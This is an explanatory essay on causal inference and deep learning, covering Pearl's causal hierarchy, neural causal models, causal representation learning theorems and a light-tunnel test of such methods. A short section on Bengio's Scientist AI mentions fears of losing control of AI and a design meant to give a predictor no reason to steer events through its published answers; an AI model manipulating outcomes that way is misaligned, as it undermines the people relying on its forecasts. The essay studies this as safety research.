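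They tested the algorithm on eight small graphs with known verdicts, four with an identifiable effect and four without. For each graph they generated 20 true models at random and drew 10,000 samples from each. They trained the pairs of networks for 3,000 passes through the data, with four runs per dataset. The gap slowly shrank when the effect was identifiable, with most gaps below 0.03 by the end, but grew quickly and stayed wide when it was not. The algorithm gave the right verdict in every trial throughout training for two of the four graphs without an identifiable effect, one of which has the same form as the diet graph without sodium.

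A second set of simulations measured how accurately neural causal models estimate the four identifiable effects, with 25 trials at each of 15 sample sizes from 1,000 to 1,000,000. For comparison, the researchers trained a model without the graph and used its P(y | x) as an estimate of P(y | do(x)). Both models fitted the observational data better as the samples grew, but the model without the graph estimated the effect correctly only for the one graph in which P(y | x) equals P(y | do(x)). The neural causal model did about as well as a leading statistical method designed to estimate such effects directly.

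In these simulations, the researchers gave the networks the correct graphs, which had only a handful of yes-or-no variables. Even so, the two sets of simulations took about 450 hours on graphics processors. Xia and colleagues also make no formal claim about what happens when training is imperfect, as it always is. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) acknowledged that the method was hard to scale up because training becomes difficult with many variables, raw data such as images come in the wrong form, and people often can't specify the whole graph. They addressed this by grouping detailed variables into broader ones, such as carbohydrates, fat and protein into calories, and used this approach to extend the method to images.

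The 2021 results partly support Pearl's claim about the remedy. As he would expect, the networks needed a causal graph supplied by someone else. But nobody had to program the rules for reasoning with it, since ordinary training was enough to find out which questions could be answered from the graph. The rules may still be the better tool in practice, because they are certain to give the right result. Xia and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid, in which a symbolic program decides whether an effect is identifiable and a network estimates it. Pearl and Huszár had recommended much the same division of work in 2018.

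### How far the theorem reaches

The causal hierarchy theorem is about data, and its proof assumes nothing about neural networks. It applies equally to a statistician or a program that reasons with logical rules, if they have the same data and no other knowledge. Bareinboim and colleagues note that extra computing time or memory makes no difference. The theorem therefore supports Pearl's limit claim, but it gives no reason to think that another kind of program would do better than a network with the same information.

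The theorem also doesn't cover what a system can learn from other sources, such as its own actions or text in which people report experiments. But the part about counterfactuals still applies to a program that acts, since experiments rarely settle counterfactual questions.

"Almost all models" refers to a mathematical measure that spreads weight smoothly over every possible model, and neither nature nor engineers choose models that way. A lamp that always follows its switch is like Model 1, because after a few experiments we know that it would have stayed dark if nobody had pressed the switch. Such models have measure zero, but most homes contain dozens of devices that work this way. Models in which a treatment affects nobody also have measure zero, as do models with no confounding, although scientists often have good reason to believe in one or the other. We therefore can't use the theorem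 to estimate how often experiments will leave a real counterfactual question open. This objection doesn't affect the step from observation to intervention, where the theorem has no exceptions.

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result, because much of the research in their field examines which assumptions make causal conclusions possible. A causal graph supplied by an expert is one such assumption. Others are less specific, and some let a program recover part of the graph from observational data.

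One of these is faithfulness, the assumption that when two variables are unrelated in the data, the reason is a missing connection rather than two effects that happen to cancel out exactly. Suppose a garden sprinkler runs on a timer, so it is equally likely to be on whether or not it rains. Both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. They are unrelated in the data overall, but related on days when the grass is wet, because if it didn't rain, the sprinkler must have been on. If wet grass caused either of them, this pattern could arise only through an exact cancellation. A program that assumes faithfulness can therefore conclude that wet grass doesn't cause rain or turn on the sprinkler.

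For other graphs, faithfulness does not determine the causal direction. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain in which X affects Z and Z affects Y with the reverse chain, in which Y affects Z and Z affects X. The same variables are related and unrelated in both chains, and the two can produce identical data. If X is a fair coin toss and each link in the first chain copies the previous value 90% of the time, then P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.82. In the reverse chain it is 0.5, because X has no effect on Y.

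Assumptions about noise can sometimes settle the direction of causation even with only two variables. Let X be the roll of a die and let Y := X + U, where U is a coin toss that adds 0 or 1. Suppose we don't know which variable is the cause, but we assume that there is no hidden common cause and that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. These assumptions hold if X is the cause, since the coin adds 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the die shows. If Y were the cause, the noise would depend on Y, because X must be 1 when Y is 1 and 6 when Y is 7, but could be 3 or 4 when Y is 4. Under these assumptions, X must therefore be the cause.

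Some causal discovery programs use this asymmetry, but it isn't always there. If the relation is a straight line and both the cause and the noise follow a normal distribution, the two directions fit equally well. If neither direction fits, the assumption about noise is false. A good fit doesn't prove the assumption true, because a hidden die that determines X and also goes into the sum for Y would produce exactly the same numbers without X having any effect on Y.

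## How did deep learning researchers come to work on causality?

In March 2019 Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the Turing Award for his part in developing deep learning. In a talk at Stanford the same month, he set deep learning the new goal of discovering the causal variables behind its data. By 2021, he and Bernhard Schölkopf, who had long worked on both machine learning and causality, had published a research programme with five others. They agreed with Pearl about much of what deep learning lacked but disagreed with him about how to supply it.

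### Two fields with little contact

Pearl's work on causes and the work that led to deep learning both began as attempts to build artificial intelligence. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen trace machine learning to Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 demonstration of the perceptron, a machine that learned from experience. Classic AI instead used programs that manipulate symbols according to hand-written rules. Computer scientists who studied causality had strong links to classic AI, while machine learning developed largely apart from it.

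In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) credits Pearl as one of the first to recognise the limits of hand-written rules. In the 1980s Pearl led the way in combining classic AI with probability theory, which produced graphical models, including Bayesian networks. Machine learning researchers adopted these models but, Schölkopf writes, largely ignored their causal meaning.

Researchers who only wanted to make predictions could ignore which variable was the cause, because a Bayesian network that links a cause and its effect predicts just as well with the arrow reversed. Pearl had worked with such networks for a long time before he tried replacing each variable's probability with a function of its causes. He recalled that "suddenly, everything began to fall into place" when he did.

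Schölkopf, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, worked in both fields. He was already well known in machine learning for his work on support vector machines, a method of classifying data that was popular before deep learning. His group then spent about ten years studying how to tell from observational data which of two variables is the cause. Many causal discovery programs look for variables that become unrelated once a third is taken into account, which can't be done with only two. The group therefore made assumptions about the functions that link cause and effect, as in the example of the die and the coin. Machine learning researchers also spend much of their time deciding which functions to allow, so the two fields had a problem in common. Schölkopf wrote a book on causal inference with Dominik Janzing and Jonas Peters in 2017, and gave talks on the subject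 at machine learning conferences and at companies such as DeepMind.

### The talks and interviews of 2019

Bengio spoke on 26 March 2019 at AAAI's *Beyond Curve Fitting*, a symposium whose title echoed Pearl's criticism. In *Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019), he argued that ordinary networks adapt badly to change because every parameter contributes to every relationship between the variables, so when one thing in the world changes, all the parameters may need adjusting. A network with a separate module for each causal mechanism would need to adjust only a few parameters. Bengio took this idea of independent mechanisms from the book by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf.

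Bengio wanted to use changes in the data, which engineers usually treat as a nuisance, as evidence of which variable is the cause. A model that has cause and effect the right way round should adapt faster to a change. Before any change, the correct model and the reversed one predict equally well, so he needed this evidence to tell them apart. His group wrote that the equal performance was not surprising and cited Pearl, so Bengio accepted the limit claim from the start.

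In May Léon Bottou, who worked at Facebook's AI research unit and New York University, spoke to a packed room at ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. According to MIT Technology Review, he criticised the habit of pooling as much varied data as possible into one training set. He thought data from different times, places or experimental conditions should be kept separate, so a network could learn the relations that hold in all of them. Such relations are more likely to be causal, and knowing them should make it possible to predict the effects of an intervention. He and his collaborators had developed a training method based on this principle, called invariant risk minimization, but had so far tried it only on simple problems such as recognising coloured digits.

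Bengio gave an interview to Wired that October, part of which reappeared in JPT's *An AI Pioneer Wants His Algorithms To Understand the "Why"*. He said machine learning assumes a trained system will be used on "the same kind of data as the training data", which is often not true in real life. He also pointed out that people don't have to live through many accidents to drive carefully, because they can imagine them.

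Schölkopf published *Causality for Machine Learning* the following month. In his example, an online shop recommends a laptop to a customer who is looking for a laptop rucksack. In the sales records, each purchase is equally good evidence of the other. But people buy the rucksack because they have a laptop, so this customer probably has one already. The shop's program had learned only an association between the purchases, which isn't enough to predict the effect of an intervention such as a recommendation.

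Bengio and Bottou both came to causality because networks did badly when conditions changed. Pearl cared about that too, but his main subject was the effects of actions such as prescribing a drug or raising a price. Deep learning researchers were therefore drawn to his critique by the robustness claim, which had much less proof behind it than the limit claim.

### The joint paper of 2021

Bengio and Schölkopf were writing papers together by September 2019, when they and five others described a network of modules that work mostly independently. In November 2020 Bengio gave a lecture in Montreal called *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Bengio, 2020), a title their joint programme later shared. He reasoned that if we drop the usual assumption that new data will resemble the training data, we need another in its place, or we have no reason to expect a network to work on the new data.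 He proposed assuming that changes in the data come from interventions on only a few mechanisms. For example, switching off a lamp changes nearly every pixel in a picture of the room but only one causal variable.

In 2021 *Towards Causal Representation Learning* expanded Schölkopf's 2019 article into a programme for both fields. Schölkopf and Francesco Locatello wrote it with five colleagues, who did not include Pearl. Schölkopf and Stefan Bauer were at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, and Locatello was at both the institute and ETH Zurich. Nan Rosemary Ke, Anirudh Goyal and Bengio were at the University of Montreal and Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded. Nal Kalchbrenner was at Google Research in Amsterdam, where Locatello had been an intern.

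Deep learning researchers co-wrote the paper, which is blunt about their own field. It describes most of machine learning's successes as large-scale pattern recognition on suitably collected data. It calls statistical learning "a rather superficial description of reality" that holds only while the experimental conditions stay fixed. This is close to Pearl's claim about description.

The admission about causal inference was that most work in the field "starts from the premise that the causal variables are given". In the hospital example, someone had already decided that severity mattered and sorted the patients into two groups. A robot with a camera receives only pixels, and no single pixel causes anything the robot's builders care about. Bengio had made the same point in his lecture. Physicists could in principle describe the world by the position and momentum of every particle, but nobody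 could compute with that description, so scientists invent broader variables that make causes easier to model. He thought machines could learn to do this too, since human brains are machines that do it.

A table by Schölkopf and colleagues shows how much work this left. It lists structural causal models as able to answer questions at all three levels of the hierarchy, but has a question mark for whether they can be learned from data. Purely statistical models are the only ones with a plain "yes" for learning from data.

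These admissions were easy to make, because the standard theory of machine learning had always explicitly assumed that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. Schölkopf had also been trying to bring the two fields together for years, so his agreement is weak evidence of what causal inference researchers in general would accept. The paper describes causal learning as an attempt at "replacing expert knowledge with weak and generic assumptions", whereas Pearl regarded expert knowledge as one of the main things a causal model should contain.

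### The Turing lecture

That July, the three winners of the award, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, published their Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI* (2021). They wrote that it is "not a realistic assumption in the real world" that a system will be used on the kind of data it was trained on. People and other agents keep changing the world, so even the best systems tend to do worse outside the laboratory. They expected larger networks to improve a great deal, but listed "fundamental deficiencies of current deep learning that cannot be overcome by scaling alone". Current systems needed too many examples, adapted to change less well than people do, and were best at tasks, such as perception, that people do without deliberate thought.

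"Deep Learning for AI" discusses causality in one short paragraph near the end. It notes that young children can discover causes, which suggests that the ability may be basic to the human brain. It cites recent work by Bottou's and Bengio's groups, and asks how to build and train networks that capture the causal properties of the world. None of the paper's 87 references is to Pearl. The paragraph on causality closely follows Bengio's lectures, so it is weak evidence of what LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton thought about the subject.

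All three did take a position on the remedy. They wanted networks that could reason in steps and handle abstract variables, as classic AI had aimed to do. But the networks were to do this with vectors of real numbers, so that ordinary training could still adjust them. That leaves no obvious place for a causal model written by a person.

### Pearl's objections

Pearl had set out his alternative seven months earlier at AI Debate 2, a symposium that Montreal AI held in December 2020. The written version of his talk, *The Domestication of Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2020), defined "deep understanding" as the ability to answer questions at all three levels of the causal hierarchy. A neural network could meet this definition however it acquired the ability, but Pearl didn't expect it to do so from data alone. He wanted a hybrid system that combines data with domain knowledge, common sense and concepts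 passed on through culture. Above all, he wanted it to have something like the innate "causal templates" that he thinks let toddlers make sense of their toys so quickly.

Bengio's lecture listed assumptions about the world, inspired by human cognition, to build into networks. One was that the high-level variables people talk about are causal, and another was that changes in the data come from local interventions. He called these inductive priors, another name for inductive biases. Like Pearl's templates, they are general expectations that a learner has before it sees any data. In *Causal Inference (CI) − A year in review*, Pearl (2023) nevertheless complained of attempts to dismiss causal inference as a kind of "inductive bias". He thought such labels could not replace the tools of causal inference, and that the causal hierarchy shows what information beyond the data would be needed to make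 them work.

The hospital example shows how Bengio's kind of assumption can help. Z in its table could be either severity before treatment or blood pressure after it. Suppose a second hospital has the same kinds of patient and the same drug, but decides by coin toss who gets it. Recovery among the treated will be 65% there if Z is severity, but 50%, as at the first hospital, if Z is blood pressure after treatment. A program with both hospitals' records can therefore tell which explanation is right without being given a causal graph.

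But the program has to assume that the hospitals differ only in how they choose patients. If the second hospital also used a stronger version of the drug, the comparison could be misleading. So Pearl is right that some assumption has to be added to the data, though it can be much less specific than a graph of the problem, as Bengio argues.

This approach turns a question about an intervention into one about a change in the data. Ying Nian Wu, a statistician at Pearl's university, stated this idea explicitly in an email that Pearl published in October 2020. Wu wrote that every model is for predicting future observations, and that a causal model simply predicts observations from a different distribution. That works for interventions, because someone can intervene and check the prediction, but not for many counterfactuals, because no future data can show whether they are true.

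### Accepted or absorbed?

Deep learning researchers may have accepted Pearl's agenda, or they may have adapted it to their own purposes while most of the field kept building larger networks.

The meetings of those years suggest that they accepted it. In December 2020, Huang, Magliacane and colleagues brought the two subjects together in *Causal Discovery and Causality-Inspired Machine Learning* at NeurIPS, the conference where Pearl had answered the question about curve fitting three years before. A year later, Pearl and Bengio helped organise a NeurIPS workshop with Schölkopf, Elias Bareinboim and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. The organisers wrote in their announcement, *Causal Inference & Machine Learning*, that explicit reference to causal relationships was "largely missing in current learning systems". One of the workshop papers had Schölkopf, Bengio, Bauer, Goyal and Ke among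 its authors.

Some researchers changed what they worked on. In 2018 Ferenc Huszár was embarrassed to have ignored the do-calculus, and by 2022 he had co-authored a paper with Schölkopf on causal discovery. It appears in UAI's *Accepted Papers* (2022), the programme of a workshop on causal representation learning.

Researchers also founded an annual conference, Causal Learning and Reasoning (CLeaR), which met for the fifth time in April 2026. It has stayed small. ML Anthology's *CLeaR 2024* (2024) lists 45 papers and its page for 2025 lists 58, while PMLR's *Causal Learning and Reasoning* (2026) contains 53. ICLR already had 1,500 submissions in 2019, though not all submissions are accepted and the big conferences publish work on causality too. Even at CLeaR, judging by their titles, only two or three of the 2026 papers are about causal representation learning, which means learning causal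 variables from raw data. Many more are about estimating effects or finding graphs among variables that someone has already chosen.

Pearl's review of 2022 was cheerful about causal inference as a whole. He reported new companies, job advertisements that asked for training in the subject, and a record of over 10,200 citations in a year, for which he linked to his own Google Scholar profile. He also listed three prizes, two awarded to economists and statisticians for work on cause and effect and one to himself. None of this shows much influence on deep learning. Pearl was pleased that the field was now arguing about whether fitting data could ever produce the abilities in question, and repeated his view that it could not.

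Each reading is right about a different part of the critique. Leading deep learning researchers accepted the limit claim and, for the systems of the time, the description claim. They took up the robustness claim as a research project. They did not accept that people should write the causal models, and relied instead on general assumptions and more varied data. A fairly small community did the work that followed, while the largest companies kept to a different approach.

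### Scientist AI

Bengio has since changed direction again. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that ChatGPT had made him fear that people would lose control of AI. Apart from policy work, he now spends nearly all his time on that problem. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal developing a system called Scientist AI. The system is meant to estimate what is true without having goals of its own, so that people can use it to check the actions of other AI systems.

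The design of Scientist AI included causal models from the beginning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model that produces possible explanations of its observations and a second component that uses these explanations to answer questions with probabilities. The explanations are supposed to form causal models, in which a separate mechanism links each statement to its direct causes.

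Bengio, Richardson and colleagues worked out the theory in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026). Their system keeps "someone wrote that X" apart from "X is true", and treats the truth of X as a possible hidden cause of what people wrote. If many independent sources report the same earthquake, the simplest explanation is that it happened. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favour facts as explanations because a single fact can account for many reports. They cite the joint paper of 2021 in support, but present this expectation as an assumption that experiments must check.

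They also use the do-operator, because publishing a prediction can change what it predicts. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead its customers to withdraw their money. The system therefore treats publishing its own answer as an intervention, and can predict the consequences of each possible answer. Its training never rewards it for those consequences, to avoid giving it a reason to steer events.

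Scientist AI continues part of the causal agenda, but it leaves out the problem that gave causal representation learning its name, which is learning the causal variables from raw data. Its variables are statements in ordinary language, so people have already supplied the concepts. Bengio said in his 2020 lecture that a learner can discover some variables only by acting in the world, but Scientist AI learns from a fixed collection of data and can't experiment during training. Its information about interventions has to come from its prior assumptions, from experiments that people recorded, or from what they wrote about causes.

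The project is also small by industry standards. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, while the summary of Wiblin's interview gives a total of about $35 million raised. A version on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Bengio told Wiblin that the leading companies could afford to try a different approach, but that competition keeps them focused on "small incremental changes" to their current one.

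## How does causal representation learning work, and what can it recover?

Unlike Scientist AI, causal representation learning has to find its causal variables and the causal relations between them in raw data. Researchers have proved that this is possible in principle if the data come from enough of the right interventions. But most successes so far have been on simulated data, and in 2025 three representative methods failed on a simple optical apparatus.

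### Why fitting the pictures is not enough

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, use pictures of two balls in a box, where the position of one ball limits where the other can be. The hidden causal variables, written z, are the four coordinates of the balls, and they follow a structural causal model. A mixing function g turns them into a picture:

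x = g(z)

The learner gets only the pictures x. It has to find an encoder, a function that recovers the coordinates from each picture, and the graph that connects those coordinates. Researchers usually assume that different positions never give the same picture, because otherwise no encoder could tell those positions apart.

It is fairly easy to train a network to squeeze each picture into four numbers and rebuild the picture from them. The trouble is that the four numbers needn't be the coordinates. Suppose there are only two hidden variables, z1 and z2, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density depends only on z1² + z2², the squared distance from the origin, so it looks the same from every angle. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, we get two new variables:

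u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2
u2 = (z2 − z1)/√2

u1 and u2 are also independent and normal with variance 1. A decoder that turns u back into z and then applies g produces the same pictures. A learner that has found u therefore fits the data perfectly, and no amount of additional data will reveal the mistake. But if someone moves z1 alone, both u1 and u2 change, so the learner will mistake one action for two.

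If g is linear and at most one of the hidden variables is normally distributed, an older technique, independent component analysis, can find them. If g is nonlinear, having non-normal variables is not enough. Ahuja and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Locatello and colleagues about disentanglement, the attempt to get a network to separate factors such as shape and colour without labels. The proof shows that, whatever distribution the independent factors have, infinitely many other sets of factors, in which every factor blends all the true ones, fit the pictures equally well. A method that finds the true factors must therefore rely on some assumption about the data or the network.

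### Two sensors and two explanations

Causal variables are harder to find than independent ones, because the learner also has to get the arrows right. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give an example with two hidden variables and two sensors. In what I will label the linked model, z2 affects z1:

z2 := e2, z1 := −z2 + e1
x1 = −2z1 + 2z2, x2 = 2z1 − z2

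Here e1 and e2 are independent noise with variance 1. In the unlinked model, neither hidden variable affects the other, but the sensors respond to them differently:

z2 := e2, z1 := e1
x1 = −2z1 + 4z2, x2 = 2z1 − 3z2

If we write the sensor readings in terms of the noise, both models give x1 = −2e1 + 4e2 and x2 = 2e1 − 3e2, so we can't tell the models apart from the data. They still give the same readings after an experiment that changes how widely e1 or e2 varies.

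A more drastic experiment can distinguish the linked model from the unlinked one. Suppose the experiment cuts z1 off from z2, so that z1 := e1 in the linked model. The variance of x1 then falls from 20 to 8. The unlinked model can reproduce the new readings only if the experiment created a link between its variables, for example z1 := z2 + e1. Anyone sure that the experiment removed influences without adding any can reject the unlinked model.

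Researchers call an intervention on a variable perfect if it removes all influence of the variable's causes on it, as this one did. The do-operator is the special case that also sets the variable to a constant. An imperfect intervention changes the variable's mechanism but leaves some of that influence in place.

### Independent mechanisms and sparse change

Even an experiment that distinguishes between the two models therefore relies on an assumption about what the experiment changed. The 2021 joint paper proposes two such general assumptions.

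One assumption is that causal mechanisms are independent of each other. By this, Schölkopf and colleagues mean that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. The variables themselves can still be closely related. For example, weather stations at higher altitudes record lower temperatures. Stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different altitudes, so P(altitude) differs between the two countries. But altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both, so P(temperature | altitude) should be nearly the same. A model of the Austrian data built from these two factors therefore needs only a new P(altitude) for Switzerland, while one built from P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature) will probably need both factors replaced.

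The other is the assumption from Bengio's 2020 lecture that only a few mechanisms change at a time, which the joint paper calls the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. A learner can use this assumption to compare sets of variables. If a change looks large when described with one set but small when described with another, the second set is more likely to be causal.

Schölkopf and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about what tends to happen, and exceptions are easy to find. A hospital that moves to another city may get new patients, doctors and equipment all at once. The hypothesis is also hard to test when nobody knows the true variables, because a researcher who sees a large change can always keep the hypothesis by concluding that the chosen variables were wrong.

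### Learning direction from the speed of adaptation

*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) develops the idea from Bengio's Stanford talk that a model with the right causal direction adapts faster to a change. In the simplest case, the learner sees two variables, A and B, and must determine which is the cause.

Let A be whether it rains and B whether people put up umbrellas. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and umbrellas go up on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. A model with the right direction, from A to B, stores these three numbers. The reversed model, from B to A, stores the share of days with umbrellas (26%) and the probability of rain on days with umbrellas (69%) and without them (3%). Both models describe the data perfectly.

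If the climate changes so that it rains on 60% of days, but people use their umbrellas as before, only one number needs correcting in the model with the right direction. In the reversed model, all three numbers must change, to 58%, 93% and 14%.

If A causes B and each can take N values, a change in how often each value of A occurs leaves the right model with N − 1 parameters to relearn and the reversed model with N² − 1. For N = 10, that is 9 parameters versus 99. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters to learn, so the right model should recover sooner. Bengio and colleagues also prove that the gradient for the parameters of an unchanged mechanism averages zero if the model has learned that mechanism correctly and has its causes right.

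They tested this with N = 10. They generated 100 training distributions and changed each one in 100 ways by altering how often the values of A occurred, for a total of 10,000 runs. In each run, both models adapted to the changed data one example at a time, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted a large test set from the same distribution. The model with the right direction typically adapted faster. The gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples and eventually closed, because either model can fit the new data given enough examples. Many short episodes, each after a different change, are therefore more informative than one long episode.

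To let the learner choose a direction for itself, Bengio and colleagues gave it a degree of belief, σ(γ), that A causes B, and trained it to reduce

R = −log[σ(γ) L(A→B) + (1 − σ(γ)) L(B→A)]

Each L is the probability a model assigned to the new examples while adapting to them. Reducing R shifts the belief towards the model that predicted better. For example, if the belief is at 50% and the A→B model assigned the new examples three times the probability that the other model did, training pulls the belief towards 75%. In the experiments, the belief started at 50% and came close to 100% within 500 episodes, for both N = 10 and N = 100.

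These experiments used the kind of change that most favors the right model. If people's umbrella habits had changed and the weather had not, the right model would have had to relearn N(N − 1) parameters. For N = 10, that is 90 parameters, compared with 99 for the wrong model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage would be smaller in such cases.

They also tried hiding the causal variables. The learner received only two mixtures of A and B, made by rotating them, and had to learn both an angle that undoes the rotation and the direction of causation. Training found one of the two correct angles. This is compatible with the earlier argument about rotations, because the learner now had data from before and after many changes, and only a correct angle confines each change to one mechanism. But this encoder had only one adjustable number, and an encoder for photographs may need millions.

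### What interventions can recover

The theorems that followed cover encoders of any size and state which data are enough to determine the hidden variables. They all allow some harmless ambiguity. Pictures alone don't determine which ball we call the first one, or whether we measure in centimetres or inches, so a learner that has only pictures can at best recover the variables up to order and scale.

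Squires et al. and Ahuja et al. began with simple mixing functions. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran et al., 2023) and *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve et al., 2023) extended the results to almost any smooth mixing function that an encoder can undo. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) returned to linear mixing but no longer required interventions on one variable at a time. In the table, "ordinary data" means data without interventions.

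| | Mechanisms of the hidden variables | Mixing function | Data needed | What the learner can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each variable | Variables and graph, up to order and scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Almost any | Polynomial | Ordinary data and one do-intervention on each variable | Variables, up to order, scale and a constant shift |
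| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear with normal noise | Almost any | Ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each variable | Variables and graph, up to order and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Almost any | Almost any | Two different perfect interventions on each variable | Variables and graph, up to order and a possibly uneven rescaling of each variable |
| Chen and colleagues | Linear with non-normal noise | Linear | At least as many sufficiently different environments as there are variables | Graph, up to order, but some variables mixed with their own causes |

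In the first four cases, the learner doesn't need to be told which variable an intervention changed. The proof by Ahuja and colleagues illustrates how this can work. Suppose we take many pictures in which the height of one ball is fixed and everything else varies, and the learner looks for an encoder with one output that stays constant across them. Because g is a polynomial, each output must be a weighted sum of the true coordinates plus a constant. If the constant output gave any weight to another coordinate, it would change whenever that coordinate did, so it can depend only on the height of the fixed ball.

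Weaker assumptions about the mechanisms and the mixing function require more interventions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make the weakest assumptions and generally need two interventions per variable. With only two hidden variables, though, ordinary data and one intervention on each are enough unless the mechanisms happen to be finely tuned to each other. Chen and colleagues report a similar pattern in 2025 work by Varıcı and colleagues, where one perfect intervention per variable is enough for linear mixing, and two per variable plus ordinary data are enough for nonlinear mixing.

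Squires and colleagues and Buchholz and colleagues both show that imperfect interventions recover less, revealing which variables lie upstream of which but not the whole graph. A learner might find that z1 affects z3 through z2 but be unable to tell whether z1 also affects z3 directly. If a variable has no intervention, then in the worst case a different model fits all the data equally well, as the unlinked model did. A researcher who wants only the graph may not need to learn how the hidden variables are distributed, since *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (2023) shows that the graph can be recovered without this.

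These results are consistent with Pearl's limit claim, because the learner always has data from interventions or from changed conditions. They count against the strongest form of his remedy claim, because nobody has to draw the graph or even name the variables. But the theorems that rely on interventions require someone to intervene on each hidden variable separately before anyone knows what the variables are. Squires and colleagues suggest treating living cells with many different small molecules and keeping only those that disrupt a single process in the cell, since they don't expect all of them to be that selective.

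Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their method allows many mechanisms to differ at once between environments, which could be data sets from different laboratories. The way each variable depends on its causes has to differ between environments in enough ways, so widespread change helps their method, whereas Bengio's works best when little changes. However, a variable can come out mixed with one of its causes if that cause also directly affects everything the variable affects. In a chain where z1 affects z2 and z2 affects z3, for example, the learner may get z3 with some z2 mixed in.

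All of these results assume unlimited data, and most also assume that g adds no noise of its own. Von Kügelgen and colleagues and Chen and colleagues further assume that the number of hidden variables is known.

### The light tunnel

Testing whether such methods work outside a simulation requires a real system whose causal variables are already known. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a light tunnel, a long chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. They set the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles of two polarising filters that the light passes through. These five settings are the hidden variables, and the camera's images are x.

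The physics is simple. The images are roughly linear in the three colours, except where the camera is overexposed. The filters dim the light by a factor close to cos²(θ1 − θ2), where θ1 and θ2 are their angles, plus a small constant because they never block all of it. Reflections off the frames show each filter's angle separately. An ordinary network trained on images labelled with the true settings could recover all five, so the images contain the necessary information.

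Gamella and colleagues chose the structural causal model that generated the settings, and it met each method's assumptions. Their check therefore tests the methods' assumptions about the mixing function, not whether real causes are related in the ways the theorems require. For comparison, they repeated each test on images from a noiseless simulator of the tunnel.

The researchers first tried the algorithm of Buchholz and colleagues, which learns by contrasting data from interventions with ordinary data. They gave it 60,000 images, with 10,000 free of any intervention and 10,000 for interventions on each of the five settings. They measured how strongly the learned variables correlated with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect score. The algorithm scored 0.89 on the simulated images and 0.29 on the real ones. The graphs it found differed from the true one by an average of 2 edges on the simulated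 images and 7.6 on the real ones. On the real images, restarting the training produced very different graphs each time.

They attribute this failure to noise. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, the camera adds errors, and the strength of the noise depends on the filters. Buchholz and colleagues can extend their theory to noise that is added to the image, but the tunnel's noise isn't of that kind, and their implementation assumes there is no noise.

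Another method, by Yao and colleagues, compares two different recordings of the same event to find the variables that affect both. It recovered the lamp's colours from the images and the light sensors, even though these sensors violated one of its assumptions. It failed to recover the angle of either filter from the images and an angle sensor. This should have been easier, because the sensor's reading is almost exactly the angle. The part of the network that processed the images did not capture the angles.

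The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences, and the researchers gave it a record of which setting they had changed at each step. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CITRIS scored 0.09 on the real data and 0.12 on the simulated data. The original method also uses the true settings to choose among trained networks, but the researchers left this out because nobody would have those settings in practice.

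Noise can't be the main problem for these two methods, because they did no better in the simulation. Gamella and colleagues suspect a combination of false assumptions and trouble with training, and can't rule out that a different network or more data would have helped. They had checked their code on the original simulated data and consulted the researchers who developed the first two methods. They later published corrections after discussions with Locatello and others, mainly to clarify that different settings of the tunnel do produce different images.

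These failures don't refute the theorems, which assume unlimited data and perfect training. But the light tunnel is much simpler than a cell or a street scene, so methods that fail on it will probably fail on those too. Researchers had missed the problem partly because they usually tested new methods on data they generated to fit their assumptions. Gamella and colleagues think the theory is already quite advanced, and want researchers to put more effort into making it work in practice.

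### When does an action count as an intervention?

Even a method that passed this test would face a more basic objection. A defender of the unlinked model of the two sensors could explain the decisive experiment by insisting that it had created a link between the model's variables, and so was not really the intended intervention.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) argues that standard causal theory cannot settle such disputes. In its example, Sofia is sure that A affects B, and tells Omar that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too, so Sofia says he must have intervened on A as well. When he eventually finds an action that sets B to 5 without changing A, she takes this as proof that she was right. If she accepts an action as an intervention on B alone only when it has the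 effects she predicted, no experiment can count against her. Someone who believed that B affects A could defend that view in the same way.

Nobody would endorse Sofia's rule, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it follows from four conditions that all sound reasonable:

- An action that has exactly the effects a model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- It doesn't also count as another intervention with different predicted effects.
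- Whether it counts doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller is considering.
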